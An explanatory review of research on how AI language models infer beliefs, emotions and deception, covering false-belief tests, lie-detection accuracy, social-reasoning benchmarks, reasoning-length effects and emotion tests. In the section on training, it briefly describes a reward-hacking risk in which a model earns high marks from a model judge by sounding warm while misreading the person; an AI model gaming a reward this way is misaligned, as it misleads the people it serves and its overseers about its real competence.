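# How well AI models understand people and detect lies, and whether training improves it

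## What is being tested: beliefs, feelings and lies

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People ask these chatbots whether a friend's message sounds hurt, what a manager really wants, or whether a seller's story is true. Psychologists and computer scientists test how well the models answer such questions, and developers try to improve the answers through further training. The questions call for different abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

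Suppose Ruth unwraps a scarf from her colleague Tom and says she is delighted, though she dislikes it. An observer could ask what Ruth believes, what she feels and whether she is deceiving Tom. She might believe that Tom chose the scarf himself and that the truth would hurt him. She might feel disappointed, or fond of Tom despite the scarf. She is deceiving him, because she wants him to believe something she thinks is false. Someone can answer one of these questions without being able to answer another. For example, a friend who saw Ruth return an identical scarf last month can tell that she is lying without knowing whether she is annoyed or touched.

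Social understanding, in the broad sense, means working out what people believe, want, feel and intend, and what a situation calls for. Emotional inference is the part of it that involves judging from someone's words or behaviour what they feel and what response they want. Deception detection means judging whether a speaker is trying to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. This depends on what the speaker believes, so checking the facts is not enough. If Ruth says a scarf is wool and it turns out to be acrylic, she may be honestly mistaken.

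### Beliefs that differ from the facts

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including beliefs that differ from the facts. The best-known test is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, adapting an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Children under four mostly choose the box, where they saw Anne put the marble. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 4 of 20 autistic children answered correctly.

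A wrong answer does not prove that a child cannot think about beliefs, since the story may just be hard to follow. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child must predict where it will appear in the photo. This task is about as difficult as the belief task but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's thoughts. A right answer isn't proof of the ability either, because a child or a language model may have seen the story before.

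In another classic task, a child looks inside a sweet tube and finds pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child's mother, who has not looked, will think is in the tube. Three-year-olds usually answer "pencils", according to *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum*.

Both tasks concern one person's belief about the world, which psychologists call a first-order belief. A second-order belief is one person's belief about another person's mind. Suppose Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble without Anne noticing her. Sally will look in the box, but Anne still thinks Sally will look in the basket. Children start to pass spoken first-order tasks at around four and second-order tasks one to three years later, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*.

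Deceiving someone draws on the same ability. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* gives the example of children hiding a toy, who begin to lay false tracks at around age four. This trick makes sense only to a child who can picture what the seeker will conclude from the tracks. Ruth does something similar when she smiles at Tom. Catching a lie is a different problem, because Ruth is withholding the fact Tom needs, while the narrator of the Sally-Anne story tells the child everything necessary.

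### Why people are bad at spotting lies

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to detect lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged strangers' statements in real time, without training or equipment. In a typical experiment, 41 judges assessed 16 messages, each under a minute long. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and just under 48% of the lies. Fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%.

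Professional experience does not seem to help. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies and found police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists no more accurate than other people. Seeing the speaker does not add much either. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who watched silent video were close to chance, while those who read a transcript did about as well as those who watched with the sound on. A language model that works only from text is therefore not at an obvious disadvantage. However, Bond and DePaulo's 54% figure covers only studies in which the person judging did not already know the speaker.

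Lies are hard to detect partly because they leave so little trace, though people across the world expect liars to look away and fidget. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars seemed somewhat more tense and told less compelling stories, but according to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, nearly three-quarters of the signs had no link to deception.

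So people may fail because they look for the wrong signs, or because even the right signs are too faint. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations and found that people rely largely on valid cues, so the main problem is that those cues are weak. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, agree but add that people make things worse by relying on body language. Wording is more informative than body language, and programs trained on labelled statements average about 74% accuracy. If Hartwig and Bond are right, correcting people's mistaken beliefs about liars will not help much.

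Weak cues explain why accuracy is low, but not why people err towards belief. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains this tendency to believe with truth-default theory. He argues that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them without considering that they might be lying. Listeners become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency, an apparent motive to lie or a warning from a third party. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), summarising the theory, notes that lying is also fairly rare and that a few prolific liars do much of it. Believing people by default is therefore sensible, though it leaves listeners open to the occasional lie. Because an honest person can look shifty, Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception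 detection*, advises an interviewer to ignore how a speaker comes across and to compare what the speaker says with what the interviewer knows of the context. In Ruth's case, the returned scarf is better evidence than her smile.

In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) cite a rival account, adaptive-lie-detector theory, which holds that people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess that the speaker is honest, because most speakers are. Both theories predict more belief than doubt, but they differ on whether listeners consider the possibility of a lie at all. The usual experiment cannot settle this, because the experimenter's question raises that possibility. Without such a prompt, Levine argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, people catch almost no lies in real time. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI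 Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that language models were even more likely than people to judge statements true. A model that does well when a researcher asks "Is this a lie?" may likewise never check for lies unprompted.

### Keeping score

A score is meaningful only if there is ground truth, an independently known answer to whether a statement was a lie or what a person felt. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) follows a strict definition that bases ground truth on evidence such as direct observation, never on inference. Only 36 of the 289 research reports it reviewed had clear and verifiable ground truth, for instance because participants described a video that the researchers could watch.

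Most datasets use weaker labels. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, graded 41 public collections of true and false statements. Seven allow every statement to be checked. In 22, the experimenters assigned who would lie, but nobody can verify the individual statements. One of these contains accounts of memorable events that some writers recalled and others imagined. A writer told to imagine an event may borrow most of it from life, and the account will still be labelled "deceptive". Loconte and colleagues found that reported accuracy is about 5.7 percentage points higher with uncheckable labels than with verifiable ones, so using uncheckable labels may make automated detectors look better than they are.

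Feelings are even harder to verify. A story's writer can decide that Ruth is disappointed, but with a real Ruth, the closest thing to ground truth is her own report, and she has already shown that she will bend the truth to be polite.

Bias complicates the scoring further. Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements honest whatever they really are, and lie bias is the tendency to judge them dishonest. Take 100 statements, ten of them lies, and a judge who calls everything true. That judge scores 90% without any skill. On a set with 50 truths and 50 lies, the same judge scores 50%. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence on the mix. It is the average of the share of truths and the share of lies that the judge gets right:

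balanced accuracy = (share of truths judged correctly + share of lies judged correctly) / 2

The judge who calls everything true scores 100% on truths and 0% on lies, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. The table compares this judge with a more discerning one, again with invented figures.

| Judge | Score when 10% are lies | Score when 50% are lies | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
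| Calls everything true | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Recognises 80% of truths and 60% of lies | 78% | 70% | 70% |

When lies are rare, the judge with no skill judges a higher percentage of statements correctly than the discerning judge. Most of the discerning judge's accusations can also be wrong, which balanced accuracy does not show. If 10 of 100 statements are lies, 18 of this judge's 24 accusations are against honest speakers.

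Bond and DePaulo averaged the two shares in the same way, so their 54% is a balanced accuracy. They also found that in studies where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to recognise fewer of the truths, and concluded that studies differ mostly in how suspicious the judges are. A forced-choice test deals with this bias by showing the judge one true and one false statement and asking which is the lie, so the judge can't accept both as true.

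### Training, context and memory

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that determine which words are likely to come next. Initial training on a large body of text sets these weights. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a task. Developers might collect thousands of short scenes like Ruth's, each with a question and the answer they want. For each example, an algorithm calculates the probability the model gave that answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Pfründer and colleagues fine-tuned a model in this way on 4,542 accounts of recalled or imagined events, then tested it on another 505 they had held back. The model labelled 78% of those correctly. Testing on held-back examples guards against simple memorisation. But these examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so the result cannot demonstrate transfer,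 which is improvement on tests that differ from the training material.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or whole conversations, and each one receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer that received higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from an answer key, human ratings or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. This method suits social tasks, such as consoling a disappointed friend, because they have many good answers and nobody has to write an ideal one. The danger is that training favours whatever earns the reward, so if the model judge gives high marks for warm phrasing, a model can raise its score by sounding warm while it misreads the person.

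Both methods change the weights, and the change carries into every later conversation. Context is the text available to the model during one session, or continuous conversation. If Ruth tells a chatbot about the scarf on Monday, it can use her account until the session ends. A new session on Tuesday won't include the account unless someone supplies it again. With a memory store, software automatically saves notes outside the model, perhaps that Ruth hides disappointment from colleagues, and puts them back into the context later. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes a related technique, in which software looks up passages from source documents, as a "cheat sheet" for an exam. The sheet gives a student more information without improving the student's ability. Similarly, a chatbot can seem to know Ruth much better after a month although its weights have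 not changed.

### What each kind of study can show

Written tests with fixed answers are easy to repeat and to compare with human scores. A high score shows that a model can draw the right inference when somebody has already picked out the relevant facts, but not that it would notice those facts in a rambling conversation or act on them. Studies that take the correct answers from participants' own reports get closer to real feelings, although people misremember and sometimes answer just to be polite.

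In lie-judging experiments, a model labels statements true or false and researchers measure its accuracy and bias. Many of the liars are volunteers following instructions, so the results may not hold for a fraudster with money at stake. Classifiers trained on labelled statements can show whether wording carries any trace of deception. They can also learn quirks of a single collection of statements, which researchers can detect only by testing on a different collection.

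Role-play and games require a model to use what it infers about others, and many games eventually reveal the hidden roles, which shows who lied. The other players are often models, or people who accept lying as part of the rules, so it is uncertain how far success against them carries over to ordinary life. Deployed systems have real users with real problems, but there is usually no ground truth about what those users think or feel, and the system may have misunderstood even a satisfied user.

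Training experiments compare a model before and after training, so with a proper control they can show that a method caused an improvement. The more the final tests differ from the training material, the better they can show whether the model has gained social understanding or just familiarity with a question format. Repeated-session studies follow the same people over days or weeks and can show whether a system's judgements about them improve. To learn why, researchers also have to run the system without its memory store, since the improvement could come from better notes or better inference.

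## Written tests of beliefs, intentions and social context

The first claims that language models have theory of mind were based on the Sally-Anne story and the container with unexpected contents. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, wrote 40 false-belief tasks and gave them to several OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 answered 93% correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Under stricter controls, the newer GPT-4 only matched children of six or seven. Kosinski argued that the ability was a by-product of learning to predict text. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave several kinds of test to models and people. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony.

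Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied by slightly changing one of the stories. In the original, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn and had no false belief, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were opaque. Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran broader stress tests and also found that small changes made the models fail. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner for hints.

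The shortcut objection is that a model may recognise a familiar kind of story and give the usual answer without working out what the character saw. Ullman's result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 did this, because anyone who follows what the character can see will find the changed question easier than the original. Much of the work since has tried to find out whether later models take the same shortcut.

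### How newer models score

Some 2026 models do better than people on stories of this kind. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a set of stories that psychologists use to test theory of mind. In one, a boy asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts that he would rather have a blue robot, but she doesn't hear. The cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot and tells him the shop had none of the toy he asked for. The model has to explain, in its own words, that the boy is surprised to see the robot because he thought his mother meant the shop had no robots.

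On 399 stories that need no pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 got every question right in 93% of stories, GPT-5.4 in 87% and people in 76%. This scoring is strict because stories have 3.3 questions on average, so someone who answers 92% of questions correctly would get every question right in only about three-quarters of stories. The test is easy in other ways. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro write the stories as puzzles for second-grade children, and the next prompt often confirms or corrects the model's last answer.

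Stories like the boy's, which combine a belief about a belief with a desire, were the hardest. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 57% of them correctly, GPT-5.4 48% and people 25%. The low human score may mean that the answer key requires more than the question makes clear. Judging by the percentages, there were only 21 such stories.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 46 types of task, 8,513 questions and 22 models. Each question has a short scene and four options, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall, while the Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%. The 22 models average over 90% on many of the questions from task types that earlier benchmarks covered, but scores on the other questions vary greatly.

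| Task in CogToM | What the model must work out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden emotions | What a character feels but conceals | GPT-5.1: 96% |
| See-Know | Whether someone knows a thing, given what they have seen | GPT-5.1: 62% |
| Multiple desires | That one person can want several things | All models: about 95% |
| Yummy-yucky | That people like different foods | All models: about 60% |
| Reader's knowledge | What a reader has or has not been told | All models: over 70% |
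| Synesthetic fallacy | How relying on one sense can mislead | All models: about 50% |
| Perception tasks | What someone else sees | Median: about 20% |

The models also score about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. Oddly, GPT-5.1 does much better on hidden emotions than on See-Know, even though children master See-Know first. Tong and colleagues conclude that models imitate social understanding from patterns in language, whereas children develop it through perception and experience.

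That may be right, but how the researchers built the questions could explain part of the pattern. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a median of 20% on perception means that models tend to pick a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.1 could not write usable new examples for one of the two perception tasks, so the researchers used a script to swap the nouns in five existing ones. A model that misreads one layout will therefore fail dozens of near-copies. On the synesthetic fallacy, pairs of human annotators agreed on only 71% of the draft questions, so some of the difficulty may come from unclear wording. GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the questions and their answers, and the researchers revised or discarded questions when people disagreed with its answers, which could inflate its score.

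### Questions designed to defeat shortcuts

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, used Ullman's trick on a larger scale. Their test, ToMBench-Hard, has 800 expert-written multiple-choice questions on beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal language. They wrote it partly to train small models. Two annotators answered each question independently, and the group discussed and revised any that the annotators answered differently.

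The traps alter what a character can see or what one character knows about another. In one scene, Mary and Mike find a hammer lying on a transparent box. Mike leaves, and Mary moves the hammer into the box. The model must say where Mary thinks Mike believes the hammer is when he returns. A model that follows the Sally-Anne pattern will choose "on the box", where Mike last saw it. The right answer is "in the box", because Mike can see through the sides and Mary knows he can.

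DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5 all scored 87% or 88% on ToM-RL, an easier public set, but only 61%, 59% and 56% respectively on ToMBench-Hard. People scored 87% or 89% on ToMBench-Hard (the paper's text and tables differ), at least 26 points higher than any of the three models. GPT-5 got 77% of the emotion questions right, but only 26% of the intention questions, on which people scored 90%.

Some lost marks reflect errors in the test rather than shortcuts. In one of the paper's showcase questions, Isabella loves rainforests and her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the model must say where. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek. The answer key gives a museum tour, although the question never mentions Ethan's tastes and the mother is not the guest. In a similar question that makes more sense, a lawyer invites a painter out, and the right answer is an art gallery, which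 the painter would enjoy. Isabella's question seems to be missing the detail about what Ethan likes. People's high scores suggest that such errors are uncommon, but the errors still make the exact size of the gap uncertain. The models were also from 2025, so the results can't be compared directly with those for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4.

Another way to stop models from relying on familiar stories is to use a test without a story. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used Schelling points. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the other to find it obvious. For example, two friends who lose each other at a station might both go to the big clock.

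In the test, two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they pick the same word. For example, one might be a tailor and the other a surgeon, with the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows, which the prompt states for both players.

| What the players know | Best word | Reason |
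|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It fits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has only one job to go on, and the tailor can foresee this |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It is the only word that doesn't depend on a job |

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. Most other models did so in only 20–30% of games in the second situation. They usually failed because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew the other player was a tailor. Two players choosing at random would both pick "scalpel" in one game in 16, so these models did better than chance, but not by much. When neither player knew the other's job, most models failed almost completely unless they were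 prompted to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. In many lost games, the models correctly described what each player knew but still chose the wrong word.

The design makes memorised answers much less useful, but the evidence so far is thin. The test used only ten sets of professions and words, and each model played only against itself. Nobody has tested people, and two people who know nothing about each other might well fail to settle on "bicycle". Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models can do the task, but most of the other models were small, and the only model that clearly succeeded, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote the scenarios.

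*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) compared how well models and people can plan actions that lead others to hold a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored 25 points above people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same as them, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 and 21 points below. GPT-5 scores far below people on ToMBench-Hard, so whether a model has reached human level depends on the test.

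### White lies, blunders and hints

Ruth's thanks for the scarf were a white lie. To understand a white lie, a reader has to see both that it is false and why it is kind. TactfulToM, a 2025 test by Yiwei Liu and colleagues, has questions about white lies in conversations. When Wu and colleagues ran it on several models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70%, o3 69% and GPT-5 47%. GPT-5 answered 98% of one kind of factual question correctly, but only about a third of the questions about detecting the lie.

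CogToM also includes white lies, along with sarcasm, jokes and faux pas, and most model scores on this group of tasks are between 80% and 95%. A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone without the speaker realising. For example, if a colleague says in front of Tom that only a fool would buy the scarf Tom bought, a listener has to notice that the colleague doesn't know it was Tom who bought it and that Tom will mind. The format probably explains much of the difference in scores between the two tests. CogToM describes a short scene with a single social puzzle, while TactfulToM requires the model to follow a conversation and track who knows the truth.

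Indirect speech is harder to score because a hint can have several plausible meanings. In one ToMBench-Hard scene, Jack is studying in a library while his friend Emily listens to music. He praises the tune and his headphones, and asks if she would like to use them. The right answer is that he wants her to turn the volume down. Someone who took his words literally would think he was being generous.

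A model can also know what a character believes and fail to use that knowledge. SimpleToM, which Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, separates these two abilities. Imagine that Tom picks up a sealed carton of milk which, unknown to him, has gone sour. The test would ask whether Tom knows the milk is sour, whether he will pay for it or complain, and, once he has paid, whether that was reasonable. The second and third answers follow from the first. Wu and colleagues report these scores:

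| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 68% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% | 50% | 22% |

Qwen3-4B's score of 22% is too low to be explained by guessing. The model probably bases its judgements on what the reader knows, and so faults Tom for buying milk that only the reader knows is sour. When the character's mental state was added to the prompt, GPT-5 scored 99% on both later questions, so it evidently could draw the right conclusion but didn't use the relevant fact without a reminder. The same addition raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour from 53% to 83%, but lowered its score on judging what was reasonable from 70% to 40%.

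This gap matters outside the test because people ask chatbots what to say to a friend or whether a colleague behaved badly, and rarely ask what someone knows. To answer well, the chatbot has to work out what the people involved believe without being told to.

### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

Developers have made models much better at mathematics by training them to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also helps with social questions by comparing five of these reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three tests. In every comparison within a model family, the reasoning models scored higher on ToMBench, a broad multiple-choice set, but lower on ToMATO, which uses conversations.

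Results were mixed on HiToM, whose questions have up to four layers of belief, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks the pumpkin is. Some of its characters also lie. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on HiToM fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on the other two tests.

Gong and colleagues first blame reasoning for too long. Unlike a step in a mathematical proof, a guess about someone's thoughts often can't be firmly checked, so a model that keeps reasoning may replace a correct first answer with a worse one. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), its score rose from 48% to 71%.

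The limit on response length may also explain the errors in long responses. The study limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 characters, at an average of about four characters per English token, and errors start to become more common around that length. Some responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer, and making the model stop early would fix that too. Hard questions also tend to produce longer responses and more mistakes. The study would be more convincing with a much higher limit.

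Listing the answer options also seems to lower reasoning models' scores. A HiToM question can list 15 possible containers, and reasoning models often try to justify one of them instead of following the story. Removing the list raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 55% to 69% and that of the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B from 48% to 63%, but lowered the ordinary version's score from 56% to 51%. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which often mentioned the options more than five times while it was still picking out the facts of a story.

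Gong and colleagues then hid the answer options until the model had finished reasoning. This helped on HiToM but not on ToMBench or ToMATO, whose questions are more open. A question about why one girl smiled at another has many sensible answers, and the options show which kind the examiner has in mind. A model may therefore gain marks by matching its answer to the options, but without them it may lose marks for a reasonable answer that the test's writers didn't think of.

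A moderate amount of reasoning often helps. When Gong and colleagues asked ordinary models to work step by step, DeepSeek-V3's score on HiToM rose from 67% to 72% and Qwen3-32B's from 53% to 65%. Wu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-5's score on TactfulToM from 47% to 65% but lowered o3's from 69% to 65%.

The effect also depends on what the model has to interpret. If a teacher says that some students passed, most listeners conclude that not all of them did, even though the sentence would be literally true if everyone had passed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without reasoning, or with more and less of it, without changing the models' weights. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models interpret at least one of the words "some" and "or" more literally. GPT-5 chose the everyday meaning of "some" 21 percentage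 points less often at its highest effort setting than at its lowest.

The shift toward reading "some" literally came late in the reasoning. With 128 tokens to think, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often than with none, but with 1,024 tokens it did so 22 points less often. It seems to reach the everyday meaning first and then drop it while checking the logic. Full reasoning did raise the same model's accuracy on other tasks, by 17.5 points on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions and by almost 11 on figurative language. Those questions require the model to connect a remark with its context, and extra steps can help it do that. DeepSeek-V4 is an exception to the main result, since reasoning made it read "some" less literally.

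The harm occurs mainly with deeply nested beliefs and with words whose ordinary meaning differs from their logical one, and some models benefit even in these cases. These results therefore don't justify a general rule that models should think less about people.

### What a pass shows

Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. Rocca and colleagues borrow the paper's distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting what others think or do) and functional theory of mind (acting sensibly on those predictions). Most written tests measure only the literal kind. SimpleToM's results show why this limitation matters, as do the Schelling games in which a model described the other player's knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

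At a 2026 workshop on theory of mind in AI, the psychologist Geoff Bird of the University of Oxford urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the proceedings, *ToM4AI 2026*, add that scientists and engineers still don't agree on what theory of mind is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) mentions another complaint, that the tests rely on a consistency that models lack. Psychologists can reasonably expect a child who passes a false-belief test to also pass a version with a transparent bag, but GPT-3.5 passed the standard test and failed that version.

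Scores on these tests carry some information. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93% on CoMMET, where models had to answer in their own words, so it could not have reached that score by matching answer options. Newer models also tend to beat older ones across many kinds of task. But a high score on one format is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

Research on what happens inside models is another way to test the shortcut objection. If a model had learned a separate trick for each type of test, its scores on false-belief stories should be a poor guide to how well it understands irony or hints. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets on pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people mean. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68, out of a maximum of 1. Theory-of-mind scores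 also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, which suggests that the correlation isn't only due to some models being better at everything.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used a method from brain imaging to identify units inside a model that responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories that don't require reasoning about minds. These units also appear to contribute to pragmatic reasoning, though the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* found similar reuse in the model it examined, which applied its mechanism for simple beliefs again when processing a belief about a belief.

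So models probably do have some general mechanism for tracking what people think, rather than only memorising test formats. But they don't necessarily use it. GPT-5 correctly identified what the character was aware of in 98% of SimpleToM's stories, but judged the character's behaviour correctly only half the time.

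## Tests of emotional inference, from set answers to people's own reports

The correct answers in a test of emotional inference can come from the test's author, outside raters or the person who had the feeling. How well models seem to do depends partly on which source the test uses.

### Answers set by a test's author

Psychologists have long used multiple-choice tests to measure emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage feelings. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

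Two of the tests are about recognising feelings. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must say whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer, relief, comes from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate events. The other three tests are about managing feelings, and their answers come from experts or from theories of coping and conflict. So the 81% means models usually agree with psychologists about what people feel and how to manage those feelings.

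The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. In one question, your boss complains that you neglected other projects after you finish an important one, and you choose which two of four thoughts you would have. Someone who admits to thinking that the boss is always unfair loses marks, even if they know that accepting the criticism would be healthier. A model has no such habits to report, so it can pick the healthier thoughts. Also, most of the people in the comparison were students.

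Memorisation may have helped the models, because the full question lists for three of the tests are online. It probably doesn't explain all of their results, since they also averaged 86% on the test about managing one's own feelings, whose questions are under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and raters found only 12% of the new situations closely similar to an old one. When 467 people each took an old test and its new version, the two were equally difficult and scores on them had a correlation of 0.46. A model needs some knowledge of what makes an answer right to write a usable question with a workable answer.

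*EmoBench* (2024) found the opposite. The best model scored well below the average person on its 400 multiple-choice questions, which Sahand Sabour and colleagues wrote by hand. Models had more trouble understanding feelings than choosing what to do about them. According to *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), the understanding questions cover mixed feelings, easily missed cues, how beliefs and experiences shape a reaction, and how different people react to the same event.

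Both results can be true. EmoBench's models date from early 2024 or before, while Schlegel and colleagues tested theirs around the end of that year. Sabour and colleagues also wrote their questions to challenge models, whereas psychologists designed the older tests to distinguish between people. The gap EmoBench found between people and models is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026. A gap did remain in a later version that adds video and sound. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) reports that people scored about 73 out of 100 on this version and the best of 19 models scored about 62.

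Models also do worse when questions are less like those in a textbook. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on FACET, which has 480 items in Chinese and English, 300 of them with set answers. Psychologists rewrote and checked items that language models had drafted.

| Task in FACET | What the model must do | Best score in English | Best score in Chinese |
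|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent emotion | Name a feeling that someone expresses openly | 60% | 67% |
| Hidden emotion | Name a feeling behind sarcasm or politeness | 38% | 58% |
| Emotion prediction | Say how someone will feel in a situation | 55% | 57% |
| Social adequacy | Choose the most tactful response | 69% | 70% |
| Crisis recognition | Grade a suicide risk from 1 to 5 | 72% | 77% |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. In one example, Mary catches her husband deleting messages to an ex-girlfriend. After he makes excuses, she remarks on how happily he and his ex are chatting and asks if he would like her to leave them to it. The test's correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

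The scoring method partly explains these low scores. A model has to pick from 62 labels, which include anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment and dissatisfaction, and it gets no credit for a near miss. In another conversation, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the answer key has "aversion" or "dissatisfaction", and many readers could defend the models' choice as well as the key's. Lv and colleagues also selected the labels for their relevance to Chinese, which may have made the English questions harder. Without human scores on the same questions, it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from recognizing the feelings and how much from choosing between similar labels.

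One of the tactful-response questions shows how much the right answer can depend on the test author's judgment. A bride asks the best man, who saw the groom misbehave at the bachelor party, whether he has noticed anything wrong. The right answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Suggesting that she talk to the groom counts as wrong, though many sensible people would do that.

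### Answers from outside raters

Using several raters makes a test less dependent on one author's opinion, but raters disagree. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that emotion labels vary between annotators, so a model can give a reasonable reading that doesn't match the official answer. Raters can also share a prejudice. In a 1976 experiment by John and Sandra Condry, people who watched the same baby's reaction tended to call it anger if they thought the baby was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl.

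Models may have learned such stereotypes from human writing. In *Angry men, sad women* (2024), Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models what emotion a man or a woman would feel in a given situation, and found gender stereotypes in the answers. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), Herbert, Sun and colleagues made male and female versions of 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, then had six models choose each person's likely emotions from a list of 26. They defined a model as unbiased if it chose each emotion equally often for men and women.

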